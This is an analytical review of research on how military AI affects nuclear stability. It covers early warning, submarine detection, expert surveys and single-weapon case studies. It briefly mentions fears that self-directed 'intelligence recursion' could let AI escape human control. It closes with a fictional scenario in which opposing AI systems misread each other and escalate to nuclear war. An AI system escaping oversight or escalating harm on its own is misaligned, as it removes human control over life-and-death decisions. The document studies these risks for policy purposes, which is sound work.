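Governments classify most data on how well their weapons work, and some of the data an analyst would want doesn't exist. For example, no warning software has ever been used to detect a real nuclear attack. Outsiders also aren't sure whether some systems exist. Horowitz reports a controversy over whether Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone, exists and, if it does, how close it is to deployment.

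Public evidence on American weapons became scarcer in 2026. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an independent office that reviews whether new weapons work and used to post its annual reports online. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes how the office removed them from public view. Readers now need a Defense Department access card, even for reports that had been public for years. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. Critics saw an attempt to avoid oversight, and members of Congress Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth to demand answers.

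The official explanation is reasonable but incomplete. AI makes it easier to combine scattered facts, but foreign intelligence services have other sources that most independent analysts lack.

The office also has fewer people to find problems. After Hegseth ordered cuts in May 2025, it lost about 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget, according to Terrill. It had 173 weapon programmes to oversee that year. Remaining staff told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that they had to take on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls (GAO, *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). In Bracken's story about the Soviet bombers, someone knew about the engines, but a weakness that nobody has documented can't be leaked or declassified later.

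Oversight of AI in particular is thin. The Pentagon adopted a plan for responsible AI in 2022, and 29 of its 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of that February, according to another GAO review covered in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Good testing would help operators learn what a system can and cannot do, and Horowitz expects such learning to get people past the period of overconfidence.

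Putting the reports back online would help analysts assess only one country's weapons. It also wouldn't show how Beijing or Moscow interprets those weapons, which may matter more for stability than whether they hit their targets.

### Whether to count the race to superintelligence

So far, AI has affected stability only through particular uses. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds another possible cause of war, the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics. It argues that a state with sole control of such a system could invent new weapons fast enough to dominate every rival, and perhaps to defeat their nuclear deterrents. Rivals could not trust that state's promises, so they would have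 a reason to attack the project before it succeeded.

Such an attack would be preventive, because it would aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger later rather than to head off an imminent attack, as in Schelling's burglar story.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want to turn this danger into a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each power would refrain from racing to build superintelligence because it expected the others to sabotage the attempt, first covertly and then, if necessary, by physical attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is feasible because the data centres are very large, give off too much heat to be easily put underground, and belong to companies with lax security. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own, because they fear it could turn a small lead into a decisive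 one or escape human control.

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, but its logic is almost the reverse. It works only if striking first achieves something, so AI projects have to remain vulnerable, whereas nuclear deterrence is stable when a first strike achieves nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM involves pre-emption while nuclear deterrence involves retaliation, and they advise states not to protect their projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation.

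Critics doubt that states could see enough to make this work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits, argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. They also question whether the threat would deter anyone, since a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as it would in an attack.

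Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still slow a determined rival by forcing it to spend heavily on protection. They add that red lines needn't be precise. Their example is that American generals have threatened nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying what would count as one, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

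Their more important reply is that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that a race raises the risk of escalation, but finds that a deterrence regime does too, and that such a regime would probably be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving.

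Much of this disagreement is about what MAIM should be compared with. It may well be safer than an uncontrolled race, but it looks worse than the mutual restraint and assurance that *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, doubt that wary rivals would accept voluntary limits without some way to detect and stop cheating.

Horowitz leaves out the race and considers only algorithms designed for specific tasks. Lonergan discusses it but doubts that a state could deter a rival from building superintelligence, because a government can't make a clear threat about a system whose characteristics nobody can describe, and there may be no obvious moment when the rival crosses the line. Lonergan thinks deterring specific uses of military AI is more realistic, but allows that threats to chips, power supplies and data centres might influence a rival.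 Lonergan also points out that a state that built superintelligence would still have to fit it into its armed forces. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* likewise argues that the advantage of reaching AGI first is easy to overstate, because decisive victory over a great power would remain extremely difficult.

These are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence would bring automatic victory. They are less reassuring about preventive war, because a government may attack over an advantage it only imagines.

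RAND researchers have since taken other approaches. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States become resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than focus on winning or slowing it.

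Horowitz's definition of strategic stability does not exclude an attack on a data centre, so leaving out the race for superintelligence is a choice about which evidence to trust. That choice is defensible because analysts can test launcher-finding software but can only speculate about superintelligence. An assessor who left the race out would have to state that the verdict holds only if nobody goes to war over it. An assessor who included the race would do better to report it separately, because an estimate of preventive war over superintelligence could easily outweigh all the others, as a single large estimate outweighed 35 smaller ones in the example with 36 pairs.

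## Broad reviews and expert surveys of AI's overall effect

An assessment with all ten of those steps would take a team of analysts years. Most attempts to cover the whole field are much quicker and rely on collecting and sorting the published arguments, surveying a few dozen experts about what they expect, or both.

Horowitz, a political scientist who was a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024, describes four ways AI could make nuclear war more likely and gives reasons to doubt each.

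### Early warning

Besides the shortage of real attacks to train on, Horowitz worries that an enemy might hack missile-warning software or feed it false signals. A government that trusted the software might also cut the number of watch officers, or the officers might stay but stop checking. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people who did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it hadn't flagged, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always right.

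Horowitz responds that armed forces test their systems because they want them to work, and that leaders dislike giving up control over whether a war escalates. He also argues that faster detection would give a president more time and less need to rely on a snap judgment, and that software doesn't get tired or angry.

The argument about time is better. The US Army presumably also wanted its Patriot air-defence system to work, but in 2003 false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe led to deadly friendly fire.

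Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describes a failure that better pattern recognition might not prevent. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which showed a Soviet attack. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so Lin thinks an AI that combined the data would almost certainly have reported an attack. Finding the error required information from outside the data, so a system that checked separately with each radar station might have done better. This suggests that some of the danger comes from routing everything through one computer.

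### Finding launchers and submarines

The second worry is that AI will help an attacker find the forces its enemy needs for retaliation. Drones could watch truck-mounted missiles for long periods while software combined the drones' images with other intelligence. At sea, sensors in chokepoints such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom could report passing submarines. The US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean programme sought to build ocean datasets and train software to track better than people can.

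Horowitz's reply rests mostly on the practical obstacles already described, such as mobile launchers and underwater drones that lack power. The drones would also have to be quiet enough to avoid detection. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors.

He accepts that this reply depends on the pace of progress. If AI, batteries, communications and strike weapons all improve faster than most experts assume, the danger will be greater.

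### Uncrewed nuclear weapons

An uncrewed nuclear-armed submarine or bomber has nobody on board to notice when something goes wrong. The argument for it is that it could patrol for longer, which could make a small force more reliable. Horowitz expects most governments to decide against uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers because they would give up some control over their weapons. The United States made that choice for its B-21 bomber. In 2016 Robin Rand, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he liked having "the man in the loop" very much.

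Russia is the exception to the prediction that nuclear powers will be careful, given its Poseidon underwater drone and some speculation about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz calls this "admittedly a large caveat". Because Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, the prediction isn't very reassuring even if it holds for the other eight nuclear powers.

### The speed of conventional war

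If AI speeds up conventional fighting, a government may fear losing before it can decide carefully what to do with its nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an attack rather than after the first explosion, or authorize commanders in advance to launch. Either policy makes a mistaken launch more likely.

Horowitz answers that nuclear war plans already allow for stressful, fast-moving conventional defeats. They do, but plans for a defeat that takes a week may not help much with one that takes an hour. He also concedes that command systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces complicate the argument, since a purely conventional attack could put nuclear forces at risk.

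Sethi (2026), a nuclear analyst in New Delhi, doubts in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* that faster information will give leaders more time. Software can save them time, but it can also speed up a conflict until they feel they have to decide quickly. Sethi points to the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy chose a naval blockade because it gave both sides time to find a political way out. Whether faster software gives leaders more time is probably also the main uncertainty about early warning. Leaders may gain a few minutes if only their own side's software gets faster, but neither side gains time if both use faster software to attack sooner.

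Horowitz answers every worry on the list, but mostly by arguing that the danger is exaggerated. Only the arguments about warning time, human error and long uncrewed patrols describe AI making war less likely. Even if Horowitz is completely right about surveillance and speed, AI's effect in those areas is roughly zero, which can't offset a real danger elsewhere.

### Why most reviews are gloomy

On 26 February 2025, Lin did a quick survey of the literature using Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. He looked for works published since 2022 that mentioned both artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons, and got several hundred results. He set aside the views of the US military and works on using AI to verify arms control, and found the rest predominantly negative.

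This is a rough method. Lin gives no count of negative and positive works, and another user might get different results from the same search. Leaving out the US military and arms control probably removed some of the most favourable writing. Lin doesn't treat the result as conclusive, and says such sentiments capture only a small part of what analysts should be discussing.

The pessimism also depends on what the writers set out to study, because a writer who looks for dangers will find more of them than benefits, whatever the true balance is. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer's review for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) covers how military AI affects the risk of nuclear escalation, and Sethi lists four ways AI could harm deterrence.

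The SIPRI review is useful because it explains who is in danger. It leaves out AI inside nuclear systems and concentrates on two conventional uses. The first is decision support, where Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish software that describes a situation, software that predicts what will happen and software that recommends what to do. They think prediction works well for outcomes governed by physical laws, such as where a missile will land, but badly for an opponent's intentions, which are what leaders most need to know in a crisis.

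The second is autonomy in weapons that could hit nuclear forces. Here they expect large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure for now, because an attacker would still need enough weapons to destroy submarines, missile silos and airbases all at once. Smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

Unlike most of the literature, SIPRI also cites real events. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which counts against the simplest version of the entanglement worry, that any conventional attack on nuclear forces leads to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have disarmed Russia, which still had its submarines and land-based missiles. Chinese leaders would see a similar American attack on China very differently.

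Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024 to include drone attacks among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. The bomber-base strikes that SIPRI cites came in 2025, so they can't have caused the change, though Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia had been increasing before the revision.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Sethi's list of dangers overlaps with the others: weapons that are easier to find, less reliable command systems, less time to decide, and exaggerated ideas of what a rival's AI can do. Her argument about command systems relies partly on quantum computers breaking encryption. Quantum computing is mainly a different technology from AI, so a review that counts it will make AI look more dangerous than it is.

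Sethi's conclusion is more optimistic than the list. No attacker can be certain that a first strike would destroy every weapon, and she thinks this doubt keeps "the foundation of nuclear deterrence intact", even if AI makes the strike more effective.

She also quotes an older argument that seems to support the opposite view. In a 2018 RAND paper, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn suggested that AI might be destabilising because it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty". This leaves open whether uncertainty makes war less or more likely.

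It probably does both, because the two sides are uncertain about different things. Suppose country A has software that gives it a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of B's missiles. A's leaders would be mad to risk a 40 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation. But B's leaders, who face a 60 per cent chance of losing their deterrent if A attacks, might well put their missiles on high alert. Sethi's argument explains why A would hold back from a deliberate disarming strike, but it gives much less reason to think B won't overreact. Sethi accepts that fear of losing a retaliatory force can push countries towards hair-trigger readiness.

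### Checklists and priorities

Some reviewers offer a way to judge each use of AI instead of an overall verdict. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) argues that the risk depends on what humans do, how far the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. These factors help explain why similar software could be fairly safe in one warning centre and dangerous in another. Officers can stop a mistake from going further if they compare the software's output with radars that work independently of it, but they have nothing to compare it with if every radar feeds the same program.

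Lin has a longer checklist, with six conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky:

- mistakes would have minor consequences
- companies are already developing something similar
- people have time to review the output
- there is a clear right answer to check it against
- the rest of the system works without the AI
- there is a way to limit the damage if it fails

Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets more of these conditions than recommending a course of action in a war. Lin says the conditions have no common scale, so he advises policymakers to look at how many of them an application meets. But a simple count gives each condition the same weight. An application that met five of the six would rank above a spare-parts program that met four, even if a mistake in that application could start a nuclear war. The first condition should surely count for more than the second.

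*Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest review. The British defence and foreign ministries commissioned it from RAND Europe. The team had four weeks, and it started with a list of 1,500 publications, reviewed about 200 and interviewed 54 officials and experts. The review's framework covers topics from domestic politics and the economy to deterrence, conventional war, nuclear war and peacebuilding.

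Such a wide search turned up effects that narrower reviews can miss. For example, Black and colleagues note that one country cannot tell by looking at another's drones how much control humans have over them, and that a software update could change the degree of control overnight. They also note that a state has to reveal a new AI capability for it to deter anyone, but revealing it helps rivals develop countermeasures.

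They then chose ten priorities, including deepfakes that mislead leaders in a crisis, the balance between attack and defence, and the stability of nuclear deterrence. They rated each by how much harm it could do, from a disadvantage in peacetime competition to catastrophe, and deliberately did not estimate how likely that harm was. They argue that multiplying probability by impact makes sense only when analysts have some confidence in both numbers. Until then, they say, governments should look for policies that would work tolerably well in many different futures.

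That is reasonable advice for a ministry, but it doesn't show whether AI makes war more likely, because a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe gets the same rating as a one-in-a-million chance. Black and colleagues call deep uncertainty one of their most important findings.

### What nearly everyone agrees on

The clearest agreement is that a human should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Sethi and Lin both say so. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, judges that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. But he does want the Pentagon to use large language models to study how conflicts escalate.

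Agreement on this point is easy to reach because hardly anyone holds the opposite view. Lin notes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. At the other extreme, nobody objects to nuclear staff using autocomplete to write reports. The arguments are about the uses in between, such as software that combines warning data or suggests options to a commander.

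Government promises are vague about this middle ground. The American and French statements cover actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which seems to include at least some of the warning and analysis beforehand. Britain promises human political control of its nuclear weapons. The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lin points out that every step from satellite detection to a confident recommendation to the president could be automated with a human still "in the loop", although that human would know only what the software had reported.

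NTI (2025), a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, draws on interviews with 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology. One concern raised in the interviews was that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because AI and other technologies can corrupt the information that the human relies on. NTI says the report presents a range of views rather than a consensus.

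### Different countries, different dangers

Chernavskikh and Palayer found that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use. The form of a promise matters, as China's decisions show. In September 2024 China declined to join about sixty countries in endorsing a statement on military AI in Seoul, but two months later it accepted a similar principle on nuclear weapons in talks with Biden.

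The reviewers also disagree about which countries to worry about. Horowitz worries most about states that doubt their ability to retaliate, and he similarly attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its weaker conventional forces. On decision support, Chernavskikh and Palayer are most concerned about countries that can launch within minutes of a warning, and name Russia and the United States. China and India usually store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover a mistake.

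These views are compatible, because a secure country may be slow to adopt risky software and still be the place where a software error would do the most damage. But each source would lead to a different ranking of dangerous countries, and CNAS covers only the United States, China and Russia, leaving out South Asia and North Korea.

McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) took a similar three-country approach in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department. They concluded that the United States, Russia and China had all recognised AI's promise and would probably explore nuclear uses of it. Officials in the three countries may therefore agree that the technology is important but not on what counts as a safe use.

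### How earlier expectations have held up

Some broad reviews are now old enough to compare with later events. Boulanin and Saalman's 2020 study drew on regional workshops with AI experts, arms control specialists and scholars of nuclear strategy. When SIPRI announced the results, it warned that pursuing military AI could damage relations between nuclear powers even before any of them had put it into nuclear systems.

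That warning has held up fairly well. Chernavskikh and Palayer think China's nuclear build-up is probably partly a response to fear of American conventional weapons, which Beijing can expect to become more autonomous. Their evidence is indirect, and they work at the same institute as Boulanin, so this is weaker than confirmation from an outsider.

Forecasts of AI's progress are harder to rely on. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when various milestones would arrive. On average, the researchers expected an algorithm to be able to do mathematical research by itself in about 45 years, but answers ranged from about 15 years to almost 85. The survey also predates today's large language models, whose rapid progress on METR's software tasks shows how quickly such forecasts can become outdated.

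Horowitz's case on surveillance assumes that AI and several other technologies will not advance faster than experts expect. Even if most experts expect slower progress, their answers differ by seventy years, so they can't give that assumption much support. His conclusion may still be right, because better software doesn't improve a submarine detector's batteries.

### What interviews can and cannot measure

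Interviews are a good way to collect possibilities. If only one of 54 experts mentions the problem of software updates, the researchers still learn of it. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the experts are typical or all rely on the same sources.

It matters a great deal when somebody uses the number of experts as evidence that a view is correct. Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If *n* experts make numerical estimates, and their errors are equally large and have an average correlation of *ρ*, then the average of their estimates is as reliable as the average from this many independent experts:

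*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Nobody has measured *ρ* for experts on AI and nuclear war. If it is 0.3, NTI's 32 interviewees are equivalent to about 3.1 independent experts and RAND Europe's 54 to about 3.2, so 22 more interviews would have added almost nothing. At that value of *ρ*, the figure could not exceed about 3.3 however many people the researchers interviewed.

There are good reasons to expect some correlation. The RAND Europe team mostly interviewed people at British organisations, along with some Europeans and Americans. The listed organisations include Palantir and BAE Systems, which sell to armed forces, but none are from Russia or China. The team reviewed literature on Russian and Chinese policy, but that is different from questioning the people who make it.

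The written reviews also depend on one another. Horowitz cites Lin, CNAS and both SIPRI studies. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite CNAS for their claim about China's build-up, and they also cite Horowitz's chapter in a 2019 SIPRI volume. In RAND Europe's report, Black and colleagues write that countries with less secure retaliatory forces may accept riskier automation, but they cite Horowitz for this, so the report and Horowitz's article are not independent support for the idea.

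## Arguments for and against studying one type of weapon at a time

Broad reviews are good at identifying many dangers, but unlike studies of a single weapon, they seldom have room to trace one danger from a piece of software to a decision to attack. Johnson chose the single-weapon approach for swarms and hypersonic weapons in one sentence and hardly defended it, so a defence has to come from the article's other premises.

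The main one is that AI "does not exist in a vacuum" but amplifies advanced weapons that already exist. If that is right, an analyst who wants to know what AI does to stability should look at the weapons it goes into. Four more reasons fit this premise, though Johnson doesn't spell them out:

- Weapons have a range, a speed and a failure rate that people can measure.
- An analyst with only one weapon to cover can trace a complete pathway.
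- Tests and wars can show whether the analyst was right.
- Arms control treaties limit particular systems, so governments can act on the findings.

All of these are reasonable, and all of them run into trouble.

### What AI adds to a weapon

If AI mostly amplifies existing weapons, analysts can easily attribute to AI an effect the weapon would have had anyway. Much of the danger Johnson sees in hypersonic missiles comes from the defender not knowing where they are going or what warhead they carry. A missile with an old-fashioned autopilot could cause the same uncertainty.

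The obvious remedy is to compare the weapon with and without AI, as in the earlier example, where only the 20 launchers that human analysts had missed counted as the software's contribution. This is fairly easy for a swarm, because the drones can't act together without software to coordinate them. AI probably accounts for a much smaller share of the danger from a hypersonic missile, yet Johnson draws the same conclusion about AI from both weapons.

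Other inventions, including hypersonic missiles, may also speed up war, but Horowitz thinks AI is unusual in combining speed with a temptation to trust the machine too much and leave judgments to it. If so, some of AI's effect comes from how the officer using the weapon behaves, which can't be learned by measuring the missile.

### Measurements and beliefs

Measurements are most useful for ruling things out, as in several of Johnson's endnotes. For example, Johnson expects in the main text that F-35 pilots will soon control small swarms flying close to their aircraft, but admits in an endnote that small drones were too slow to keep up.

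Johnson also thinks that what states believe about AI matters as much as what it can do. He describes a serious technical dispute about whether swarms could find missile submarines, then says that the mere perception of such a threat would create distrust, whoever is right. Measuring what swarms can do would therefore not change his conclusion. He also writes that underestimating immature autonomous systems would be severely destabilising. Together, these claims make a weapon destabilising whether a government fears it or doesn't fear it enough, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against both.

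The best reply is that beliefs respond to evidence. If a weapon publicly performs below expectations for long enough, people should become less afraid of it, and an analyst who measured its performance properly will have known its shortcomings earlier than most.

### Checking claims against a war

*Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (Tracy, 2026) provides some evidence that this happens. It compares what people expected of four Russian weapons with how the weapons performed in Ukraine. The clearest case is the Kinzhal, an air-launched missile that Russia and many Western commentators called hypersonic. In 2020 Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told the Senate there was no defence against hypersonic missiles.

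Russia first used the Kinzhal in March 2022. In May 2023 Ukraine shot one down with a Patriot system, and twelve days later it shot down six more. The type of interceptor it used dated from the late 1990s. Ukraine has since reportedly succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts to intercept the missile. The director of the US Missile Defense Agency later told Congress that defence against hypersonic missiles was feasible.

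A one-in-four success rate refutes "no defence", but it wouldn't greatly comfort a government with missile launchers to protect.

After the bad news about the Kinzhal, some commentators decided that it was not a true hypersonic weapon and moved their expectations to another missile, the Tsirkon. Russia apparently first used the Tsirkon in February 2024, and by the end of that year Ukraine had reportedly intercepted slightly more than a third of those fired. Analysts who want to use evidence from wars to test their claims about a type of weapon have to say beforehand which weapons belong to it.

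Tracy's method also helps answer the common objection that people who study one weapon tend to pick a frightening one. Tracy started with a category, long-range precision-strike weapons, and examined systems that Russia first used in this war, whatever their reputation. The study therefore included the UMPK glide bomb, which analysts had largely ignored and which worked better than they expected. Expectations were wrong for all four weapons, and people soon came to see each as a fairly normal part of war.

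Analysts have ordinary reasons to pick worrying cases. Tracy notes that forecasters rely too much on extreme past events, that a weapon's promoters need attention and money, and that weapons programmes often fund the researchers who might criticise them. Texas National Security Review's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), an interview with Tracy, adds that forecasters face little accountability.

In an endnote to the 2020 article, Johnson judged that drones were unlikely to become a credible threat to nuclear forces within five years. In another, he wrote that most nuclear sites were too far inland for small drones to reach unless another vehicle carried them there. His forecast held for almost exactly five years. Then, in 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and hit bomber bases. This was roughly the exception Johnson had allowed for, though parked bombers are much easier targets than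 missile silos.

None of this directly tests a claim about stability. A Patriot's success against a Kinzhal doesn't show how Beijing would react to an American missile flying towards China. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) offer slightly more direct evidence in *Introduction*, the opening essay of the journal issue that included Tracy's article. They observe that the use of cyberattacks, satellites and hypersonic missiles in Ukraine has not so far contributed to nuclear escalation, though they think it is too early to be sure of the lesson.

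### The last step of the pathway

The main strength of a narrow study is that it can trace every step from a sensor to a frightened government. Anyone who says that swarms threaten a submarine force has to show that the sensors, batteries and underwater communications would all work, because the technical argument fails if any of them does. A review of dozens of technologies has to assume most of this without checking it.

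The last step is political, however, and the weapon's specifications don't help in assessing it. Johnson relies on the idea that a state in danger of losing its nuclear weapons may feel it has to use them. Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, calls this a false dilemma, because a government that fears for its missiles has other options, all less dangerous than starting a nuclear war. He is right, but some of those options, such as putting missiles on high alert, make a mistaken launch more likely. His objection therefore makes Johnson's pathway less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

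Kroenig objects more broadly that studies of technology treat states as interchangeable. He expects the United States and its allies to use new weapons to defend the existing international order, and Russia and China to use them to overturn it. If he is right, the same missile could be stabilising if the United States had it but destabilising if Russia did. This criticism applies less to Johnson than to others, because he writes mainly about China and the United States and points out that new sensors threaten a small submarine force more than a large one.

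Kroenig's alternative also depends on who is judging. He finds it extremely difficult to imagine the United States using a new military advantage to attack Russia or China, but crisis stability depends on whether Chinese leaders also find this difficult to imagine.

A 2019 journal issue on emerging technologies, edited by Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge, contains better evidence that politics matters. Grauer (2020) describes the issue in detail in *Article Review 137*. Talmadge studied Cold War advances in nuclear weapons, precision targeting and command systems, and found that they rarely created a reason to escalate by themselves. More often, they accelerated pressures that came from political and military decisions. Jacquelyn Schneider, another contributor, argued that centralised information networks give both sides a reason to strike first if the networks can be attacked,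 and that more diffuse networks are safer. The effect therefore depends on how a state chooses to build its network.

A policy brief from Queen's University in Canada similarly argues that Canadian threat assessments fixate on hypersonic technology, although politics and geography matter at least as much.

### Combinations and countermeasures

Grauer objects that the essays in the 2019 issue mostly treat technologies in isolation, although armed forces will use them together. Trinkunas and Lin give an example of a combined threat that a study of one weapon could miss. AI-enabled surveillance, swarms of stealthy long-range vehicles and very fast missiles might together put even mobile launchers and submarines at some additional risk, although each technology alone might leave most of them safe.

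Johnson avoids part of this problem because he considers swarms that clear the way for hypersonic missiles. But his design does not require him to look for combinations with a third technology. Grauer's example is a hypersonic strike together with a cyberattack, and Johnson refers readers to a separate paper for cyber operations. Analysts can add missing combinations later, but they need several studies to do so.

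Countermeasures are easier to include, though forecasters often forget them. Before the First World War, people thought there would be no defence against poison gas. Soldiers then found that gas masks worked and that rags soaked in urine helped somewhat. Tracy recounts that by the end of the war, many combatants thought gas was not very different from high explosives.

The balance can also shift as both sides buy more of the same weapon. In the 2019 issue, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled investment in cyber weapons and found that it helps attackers at first and defenders later. Swarms might follow the same pattern, whereas more precision-guided missiles would probably keep helping attackers. An analyst who studied only the first few swarms might therefore wrongly conclude that the larger ones that follow will also favour attack.

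Some effects come from several weapons together. In *False Sense of Supremacy*, Favaro and Williams (2023) examined several technologies in the war in Ukraine and argued that emerging technologies had made Russia overconfident. According to Tracy's summary of their argument, this overconfidence partly explains why Russia started the war. A study of the Kinzhal missile alone could easily have missed this effect.

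### What arms control can act on

A study of one weapon can help negotiators in a way that an overall assessment of AI cannot, because a treaty needs an object that inspectors can recognise. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 covered such an object, intermediate-range ballistic missiles, and kept them out of American and Russian forces for about three decades. In the 2019 issue, Heather Williams argued that rivals could also agree on limits for hypersonic glide vehicles, provided the limits were flexible.

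Studying one type of weapon at a time works badly for software. *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?* (Nelson, 2025) examines four emerging military technologies and argues that some uses may strengthen defences, especially if arms control deals with the qualities of weapons rather than their numbers. But one such quality, a drone's degree of autonomy, is not visible from outside, as Black and colleagues noted.

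Agreements on AI may therefore have to cover behaviour. Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, based on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which countries would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. He also suggests a possible agreement on human involvement in early warning. Neither requires choosing a type of weapon first.

### From two weapons to a general conclusion

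Johnson writes at the start of the abstract that conventional weapons with AI "might" affect strategic stability, but concludes that a new generation of them "will" make inadvertent escalation more likely. In between, Johnson presents two case studies, despite announcing three.

The cases can't support such a general claim. Johnson set out to identify the AI innovations that pose the greatest risks to nuclear stability, so he was looking for worrying examples. He presents the cases as illustrations of how AI might cause escalation. They show that plausible routes to escalation exist, but not how common these routes are or how often a stabilising effect outweighs them. Johnson mentions some stabilising effects, such as swarms that help to block incoming missiles and warning systems that make China more confident its forces would survive, but he leaves them out of the conclusion.

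Johnson's conclusion doesn't seem to come from his cases. His opening page already says that AI-augmented weapons will compound the risk of escalation. He bases this on broader premises about the speed of war, competition among several nuclear powers and governments' haste to adopt unreliable software. Those premises may be true, but he uses swarms and hypersonic missiles to illustrate them rather than test them.

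A bigger sample would help, as a purely illustrative calculation shows. Suppose an analyst picks two AI-enabled weapons at random and both turn out to be destabilising. If only 22 per cent of all such weapons were destabilising, this would still happen about one time in twenty:

0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05

So the two cases would be weak evidence that most AI-enabled weapons are destabilising. With ten random cases, all destabilising, the same calculation gives 74 per cent instead of 22. There is no complete list of weapons to sample from at random, and counting cases does not measure the size of each effect. But Tracy's approach of fixing a category first would clearly improve on choosing the two most alarming examples.

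Studies of particular technologies can reach very different conclusions depending on their choice of cases and premises. Contributors to the 2019 issue also studied particular technologies, but Grauer took their core finding to be that the dire predictions are not justified, which is nearly the opposite of Johnson's conclusion.

The six main essays aren't a fair test of Johnson's argument either, because only one was primarily about AI and none covered arms races, crises and escalation during a war together. The contributors also defined strategic stability in different ways. Grauer asks whether strategic stability would have fallen overall if a treaty stopped hypersonic weapons from causing arms races and first strikes, but the weapons still encouraged escalation once a war had begun. The answer depends on which definition is used.

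### Dividing the field by weapon or by function

An analyst can also divide the field by function, such as warning, command or surveillance. Horowitz mostly does this, although one of his four headings, uncrewed vehicles with nuclear weapons, is a type of weapon. Johnson also starts with functions, listing strategic uses of AI that include surveillance, command systems, missile defence, faster decisions and cyber operations. In his case studies he then turns to swarms and missiles, and discusses the other uses mainly where they affect those weapons.

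Johnson's later work moved towards studying functions. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* deals with command systems, retaliatory forces and how people and machines work together. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) uses fictional scenarios. In one, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel. AI systems on each side interpret the other side's response as aggression, and the conflict becomes a limited nuclear war within 48 hours.

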